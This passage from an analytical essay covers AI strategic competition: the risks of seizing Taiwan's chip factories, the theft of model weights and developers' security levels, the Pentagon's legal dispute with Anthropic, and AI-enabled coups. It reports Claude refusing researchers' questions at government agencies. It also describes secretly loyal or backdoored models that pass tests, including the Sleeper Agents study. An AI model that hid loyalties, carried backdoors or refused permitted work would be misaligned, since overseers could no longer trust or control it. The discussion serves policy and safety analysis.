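The last row describes a conflict between two American policies. In November 2024 the United States ordered TSMC to stop supplying its most advanced AI chips to Chinese customers, although Chinese companies could still order other advanced chips, such as those for phones. Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, argued in 2025 that the United States would be safer if China depended on TSMC, since China would then have more to lose from a war. But the controls slow China's progress in AI, so Washington has to weigh the danger of faster Chinese progress against the danger of war.

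Taiwanese officials have been cool towards the proposal, though it is supposed to protect Taiwan. Chen Ming-tong, then the head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, told parliament in 2022 that there was no need to destroy the factories because they couldn't run without foreign equipment. In 2023, after the American congressman Seth Moulton mentioned the idea of blowing up TSMC, Taiwan's defence minister said the armed forces would not tolerate it. Destroying the factories would leave an occupied population without its main industry and give other countries one less reason to come to its rescue. An automatic mechanism could also go off by mistake.

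Disabling the machines remotely avoids much of this harm, because TSMC could restart them if the invasion failed. But China could also hope to have them restarted under a later settlement. McKinney and Harris wanted to rule that out, which only destroying the machines would do.

### What a stolen model is worth

Stealing an AI model doesn't require an invasion. If a model consists of a trillion numbers, called weights, and each takes up one byte, it fits on a portable drive. The copy works as well as the original. The owner can still use its own copy, may not notice the theft, and can't get the stolen one back. Developers can encrypt the weights they store, but that doesn't help once somebody has an unencrypted copy.

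Two early cases show how little an owner can do once a model has leaked. In October 2022 someone broke into the systems of NovelAI, a small company. Its image-generating model appeared online, and hobbyists were soon running it. In March 2023 the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model leaked about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. Meta asked websites to take the copies down, but too many people had already downloaded the weights for this to stop their spread.

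A thief needs chips to run a stolen model. One server with eight of the better AI chips, which costs a few hundred thousand dollars, has just enough memory to hold a one-terabyte model. That may be enough for a spy agency that wants help with hacking. Offering the model to millions of people would take many thousands of chips, so a country that is short of chips gains less from theft than one would expect from the model's quality.

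A stolen model also loses value as freely downloadable models catch up with it, and open models have recently trailed the best closed ones by only a few months. Suppose a stolen model is initially worth 10 a month more than the best open one, and this advantage shrinks steadily to zero. If that takes three months, the theft is worth 15 in total. If it takes a year, the theft is worth 60. An operation that costs 20 makes sense only in the second case, unless the thief has a use for the model that takes just a few weeks.

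The thief may gain more by using the stolen model to develop its own. It could train the model further, remove its safeguards, or study it to learn how to build the next one. But the thief would lack the developer's monitoring systems, so it might find the model harder to control than the developer did.

Training methods may be worth more than weights, because they age more slowly and an engineer can memorise them. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in March 2025 that some of his industry's secrets were a few lines of code worth $100 million. He was sure that people were trying to steal them and thought they might be succeeding. He gave no evidence, and his company favours stricter controls on China.

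### How well developers guard their weights

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues, defines five security levels by the most capable attacker that a developer at each level should be able to stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Skilled individuals and small groups looking for an easy target |
| 3 | Criminal organisations and disloyal employees |
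| 4 | The ordinary operations of the leading state hacking agencies |
| 5 | The same agencies' highest-priority operations |

The fifth level requires withstanding an operation with about a thousand experts and up to a billion dollars. According to the report, no company could yet do this, and reaching the level would probably require help from national security agencies. Its recommendations included keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely watched systems and giving fewer people access.

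Developers say they have since improved their security. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it introduced more than 100 security measures, including two-person approval for access to the weights and limits on how fast data can leave its systems. It said these should stop most criminals and other private attackers, but did not claim they would stop the most sophisticated states. In July 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had moved valuable technology onto computers without internet access and introduced fingerprint checks. In February 2026, Anthropic's revised safety policy still relied on RAND's judgement that a company acting alone could not reach the fifth level.

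Governments have asked for less than that. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule restricting exports of the weights of the most capable closed models, but the Trump administration withdrew it in May, before companies had to comply. In its July 2025 AI plan, the Trump administration called for government and industry to work together against hackers and disloyal employees. A California law in force since January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish how they protect their unreleased weights, but lets them choose the level of protection.

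No leading developer appears to have confirmed that anyone stole the weights of its best closed model. This is only mildly reassuring, because a skilled thief would try to leave no trace and companies are reluctant to announce thefts. The known cases involve other secrets. The *New York Times* reported in 2024 that a hacker had read OpenAI employees' internal discussions the year before but had not reached the systems that held its models. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage. He had taken thousands of pages about Google's AI chips and data centres while planning a company in China.

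The table compares the two prizes.

| | Taiwan's most advanced chip factories | The weights of a leading closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of taking | A war, possibly with the United States | At most about a billion dollars, on RAND's assumptions |
| Usability after capture | Poor at first, because foreign suppliers can withhold parts and disable machines | Immediate for anyone with enough chips, but the advantage fades within months |
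| Loss to the owner | The factories, most of the staff and nearly all the income | Part of its lead, though it keeps a working model |
| Reversibility | The owner might recover the factories and restart disabled machines, but not destroyed ones | None |

### How the fear of theft changes what owners do

An owner who expects theft can guard the technology more closely, but this slows the work because engineers have to wait for approvals and can't share what they know with colleagues. Suppose a company gains 10 for every month it stays ahead of a rival, and the rival has a 50% chance of stealing its model at once and catching up. Better security would cut that chance to 10% but shorten the company's lead by two months.

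| Company's lead | Expected gain with ordinary security | Expected gain with better security |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 60 | 90 |
| 6 months | 30 | 36 |
| 3 months | 15 | 9 |

With these numbers, better security is worthwhile only if the lead is longer than four and a half months. A company in a close race therefore has the least reason to protect its model, even though the model may be just as dangerous if stolen. American developers face this difficulty because their closest competitors are usually other American companies, which can overtake them during the delay. A security rule that bound all of them would remove that disadvantage, much as Amodei's proposed waiting period is meant to do for safety work.

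The other response is to build faster. A stolen model loses its value only if somebody produces a better one. If a company makes one important model a year, a thief who copies it on completion has a model as good as the company's for the whole year. If the company makes four, the thief has to succeed four times to keep up, and with a 50% chance on each attempt, the chance of doing so is about 6%. Building faster protects the owner a little, but it also leaves less time for testing, and each new model gives the thief another target.

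A company with a long lead can delay its next model until its security is better. Tight security can also alarm a rival government. Katzke and Futerman warned that a state that can't steal its rival's work has more reason to attack it.

Fear of theft may also lead some AI companies to invest less, for the reasons Arrow gave about copying. Fear that chip factories will be seized has mostly led governments to pay for new ones elsewhere. TSMC's first plant in Arizona began making advanced chips in late 2024, and in March 2025 the company raised its planned investment there to $165 billion. In a January 2026 trade agreement, Taiwanese technology companies promised to invest at least $250 billion in the United States. But TSMC still introduces its newest processes in Taiwan, with the government's support. Many Taiwanese believe that the factories give other countries a reason to defend the island,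 and worry that this protection will weaken as more advanced plants open abroad.

An American factory would be much harder for China to capture, but it takes years to build and depends on many of the same suppliers. Better security for AI models could arrive sooner, but a company deciding how much to spend on it counts mainly its own losses, and much of the harm from a stolen model could fall on other people. A government worried about that harm has reason to demand more protection than companies would choose.

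## Governments and insiders who take control at home

A government can require a company to guard its technology against thieves, but it may also want a say in how people use it. If the company can turn customers away or forbid certain uses, the government has a reason to take over the technology, or at least the company's power to refuse. It can do this through contracts, regulations and the courts, without military force.

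But engineers may leave after a takeover. Suppose an AI model is worth 100 to the armed forces, and the uses its maker forbids account for 5 of that. The model is then worth 95 if the company stays in charge. If a takeover removed the restrictions but drove away enough engineers to cut the model's value by 10%, it would be worth only 90. The armed forces gain from a takeover only when the forbidden uses are worth more than the lost expertise.

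### The competence–control trade-off

Johansen and Kruck (2025), in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*, argue that a state can't get the most out of private experts and fully control them at the same time. Strict control weakens the independent expertise that made the experts useful. With loose control, companies decide what to develop and whom to sell it to. Rapid technological change should lead governments to give companies more freedom, and strong rivalry with other states should make them less willing to. The theory predicts four arrangements, each of which Johansen and Kruck find in a different period of American policy:

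| | Moderate rivalry | Strong rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate technological change | State and companies develop technology together (1990s) | State builds up its own laboratories (mid to late 2010s) |
| Strong technological change | Companies largely regulate themselves (2000s to mid-2010s) | State buys from companies under strict rules (early 2020s) |

They tested the theory on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention. One of their measures of rivalry was military spending. The United States spent about thirteen times as much as China in the 1990s, seven times as much in 2010 and 3.7 times as much in 2015. They measured technological change by patents and the computing power used to train AI. They then searched official documents for evidence that these pressures had influenced policy.

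Working closely with a contractor and doing more research in-house both disappointed US defense officials. In the 2000s the Army treated Boeing almost as a partner in a project to link crewed and uncrewed vehicles, then struggled to oversee the company and eventually cancelled the project. In the 2010s the Defense Department put more money into its own research, but private companies were better at attracting talent.

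Party politics explains the changes less well. Companies could operate freely under George W. Bush and during Barack Obama's first term, and the effort to build up state laboratories began under Obama and peaked under Donald Trump. But the test is weak because each combination of rivalry and technological change occurs only once, all in one country. It also seems doubtful that technological change was only moderate in the late 2010s. Patenting levelled off for a time, but the transformer, the design behind today's language models, dates from 2017.

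### The American atomic monopoly

Congress chose almost complete state control in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The Act gave a new civilian Atomic Energy Commission ownership of all fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium that can fuel a bomb) and of nearly all the plants that produced it. It abolished private patents on atomic weapons. Most information about making weapons or fissionable material became secret as soon as it existed, without an official having to classify it. The Act also cut off Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the first bombs, from this information.

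The Atomic Energy Commission kept its access to expertise by hiring contractors. General Electric ran the plutonium plant at Hanford, and the University of California managed the Los Alamos laboratory. By the usual estimates, the American stockpile grew from about nine bombs in 1946 to more than a thousand in 1953. State ownership did little obvious harm to the weapons program, since the government was the only customer. Civilian nuclear power fared worse, because companies couldn't own a reactor or see much of the research they needed to design one.

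In 1954 Congress let companies own reactors under licence, patent civilian inventions and see more of the secret research, and it allowed more sharing with allies. The government kept control of weapons, and it owned the reactor fuel until 1964. Its monopoly protected less than it once had, because the Soviet Union and Britain had tested bombs by then. President Eisenhower wanted private money for nuclear power, and supporters of the change feared other countries would take the lead. A small Soviet reactor had begun supplying electricity that June. American companies remained cautious because a single accident could bankrupt them, so in 1957 Congress limited their liability.

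The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is an imperfect precedent for AI. The US government had paid for the bomb from the start, so the Act mostly moved the government's own property from the army to a civilian agency. To nationalise an AI company, the government would have to take something that private investors had paid for and keep employees whom other companies wanted to hire.

### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

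American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the department told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes what followed.

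Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for the first, and that existing surveillance law had not anticipated what AI could do. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to drop these two as well. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, its partners and other federal agencies. Alternatively, he might compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private production for national defence. It is unclear whether that law could force a company to retrain a model.

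Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company. In early March the department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws.

The judge in California, Rita Lin, saw a contradiction in Hegseth's threats, since one treated Anthropic as essential to national security and the other as a danger to it. But both made refusing worse for Anthropic. Hegseth had also said that the department had many other suppliers, none of which would "hold any veto power", so it had less need to compel Anthropic. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic presented evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, potentially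 far more than the agreement itself, so other companies could see what a refusal might cost them.

Anthropic sued in two courts because each law had its own route for appeal.

| | District court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Risk the law covers | Sabotage by an "adversary" | Sabotage or other manipulation by "any person" |
| First ruling | 26 March: for Anthropic | 8 April: refused to suspend the designation |
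| Main ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation upheld, 2–1 |

The courts had to consider what control Anthropic still had over a model it had delivered. The company can't enforce its usage policy by technical means or directly see how the department uses Claude. Judge Lin noted that the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could access the deployed system. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it, and had not given the company a fair chance to respond beforehand.

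The appeals court was more concerned with training, which shapes what a model will refuse to do even after its maker loses access to it. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block legitimate military work, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions but thought the law didn't require bad intent. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law did require it.

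The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the evidence that persuaded the majority. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a potential military operation would break its terms of use. Other evidence makes both facts less clear. Judge Lin's order describes refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked with the government to fix the problem. Amodei had said publicly that his company had never objected to particular military operations.

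The department's concern is nevertheless reasonable, because soldiers could die if a model refused to help during an operation. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of essential AI keeps control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to choose another supplier, which Judge Lin agreed the department was free to do, but a weaker reason to forbid contractors from dealing with the company on work unrelated to the military.

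Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains how both rulings can stand. The California court's permanent injunction still blocks the designation under the first law and related measures by other agencies, while the department may exclude Anthropic's products from its own contracts under the second. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, with no decision announced, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear it.

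The dispute broadly fits Johansen and Kruck's category of strict rules for private suppliers, with heavy penalties for refusal. The department gained control but gave up a model whose "exquisite capabilities" Hegseth had praised. It may also have made some engineers at other companies less willing to help, since employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in their personal capacities supporting Anthropic.

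### Coups with fewer accomplices

Soldiers, like companies, can refuse to help someone take control. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Many of the soldiers were reluctant to use force, enough legislators got inside to vote against the decree, and Yoon lifted it about six hours later. The Algiers revolt of 1961 failed largely because conscripts would not follow the rebel generals.

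AI that reliably obeyed whoever commanded it could remove this obstacle. Suppose a plot needs ten commanders, each with an 80% chance of cooperating. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten cooperate is about 11%. If AI systems replace eight of them, the chance rises to 64%. If the plotters value taking power at 100 and failure at −50, the expected value of an attempt rises from −34 with ten commanders to 46 with two.

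Katzke and Futerman point out that a technology strong enough to defeat foreign armies would give its controllers the same advantage over their own country. Those controllers might be a single company, project leader or part of the security services. A race makes the danger worse because developers work quickly and secretly, without public oversight.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways AI could enable a coup. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems openly loyal to him. A developer could build systems that pass every test but are secretly loyal to one person. Or a few insiders could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan, hack, persuade and design weapons until they were strong enough to take power.

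Coup plotters may already have the authority to unlock the system, as in the Soviet coup attempt of 1991. Better control over what an AI system does makes it more attractive to them, because AI that sometimes disobeyed would be as unreliable as reluctant troops.

### Doubts about the danger

AI can't yet replace an army. Soldiers still do most of the work, and the technicians who maintain data centres and drones could stop working. Replacing them all would take a ruler years, and opponents could notice in that time. This objection is strong today but weakens as armed forces automate, and the second and third routes would be harder to detect.

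The calculation may also exaggerate how much human reluctance protects a country. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that officers often wait to see which side is winning. If all ten commanders copied the first, the plot would already have an 80% chance, and replacing eight of them would not raise it.

Competing AI systems might also stop a plotter. If several companies and agencies had similar models, a group that captured one would face opponents who had the others. Davidson and colleagues worry that this balance could fail if one project used AI to speed up its own research and pulled far ahead.

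### Dividing authority

One safeguard is to require several people to approve the most dangerous uses. Suppose three officials share authority over a system, each with a 5% chance of being willing to abuse it and a 90% chance of being reachable in an emergency.

| Approvals needed | Chance that enough would abuse it | Chance that enough can be reached |
|---|---|---|
| One | 14.3% | 99.9% |
| Two | 0.7% | 97.2% |
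| Three | 0.01% | 72.9% |

Requiring two approvals prevents most of the abuse and reduces readiness only slightly. But the calculation assumes that the officials decide independently. If a president can appoint and dismiss all three, requiring two approvals may protect little better than requiring one. Approval from a court or a legislature would be more independent but slower.

Davidson and colleagues also want developers to ban the use of their systems for coups, monitor how their own staff use them, and share advanced abilities with several institutions. Logs would help investigators only if the plotters couldn't delete them, so an outside body should hold a copy. The outside auditor in the White House accord is a small step in this direction. Sharing access with more institutions also gives thieves more targets.

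Auditors would have to look for secret loyalties as well. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. In a 2025 experiment by Anthropic, three of four teams found a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. The fourth team could only query the model, without access to its weights or training data, so auditors would probably need more access than an ordinary customer gets.

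Katzke and Futerman suggest that a superintelligence should follow moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions, much as soldiers should refuse illegal orders. Anthropic's published principles for Claude similarly direct it to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. But a model that can refuse an illegal order may also wrongly refuse a legal one, and its developer decides how to train it to tell them apart, which is close to what the Defense Department feared. A legislature could set the limits instead and let independent auditors test the model against them before the armed forces used it. Commanders would know in advance what the model would refuse, and neither the company nor the president could quietly change the rules.
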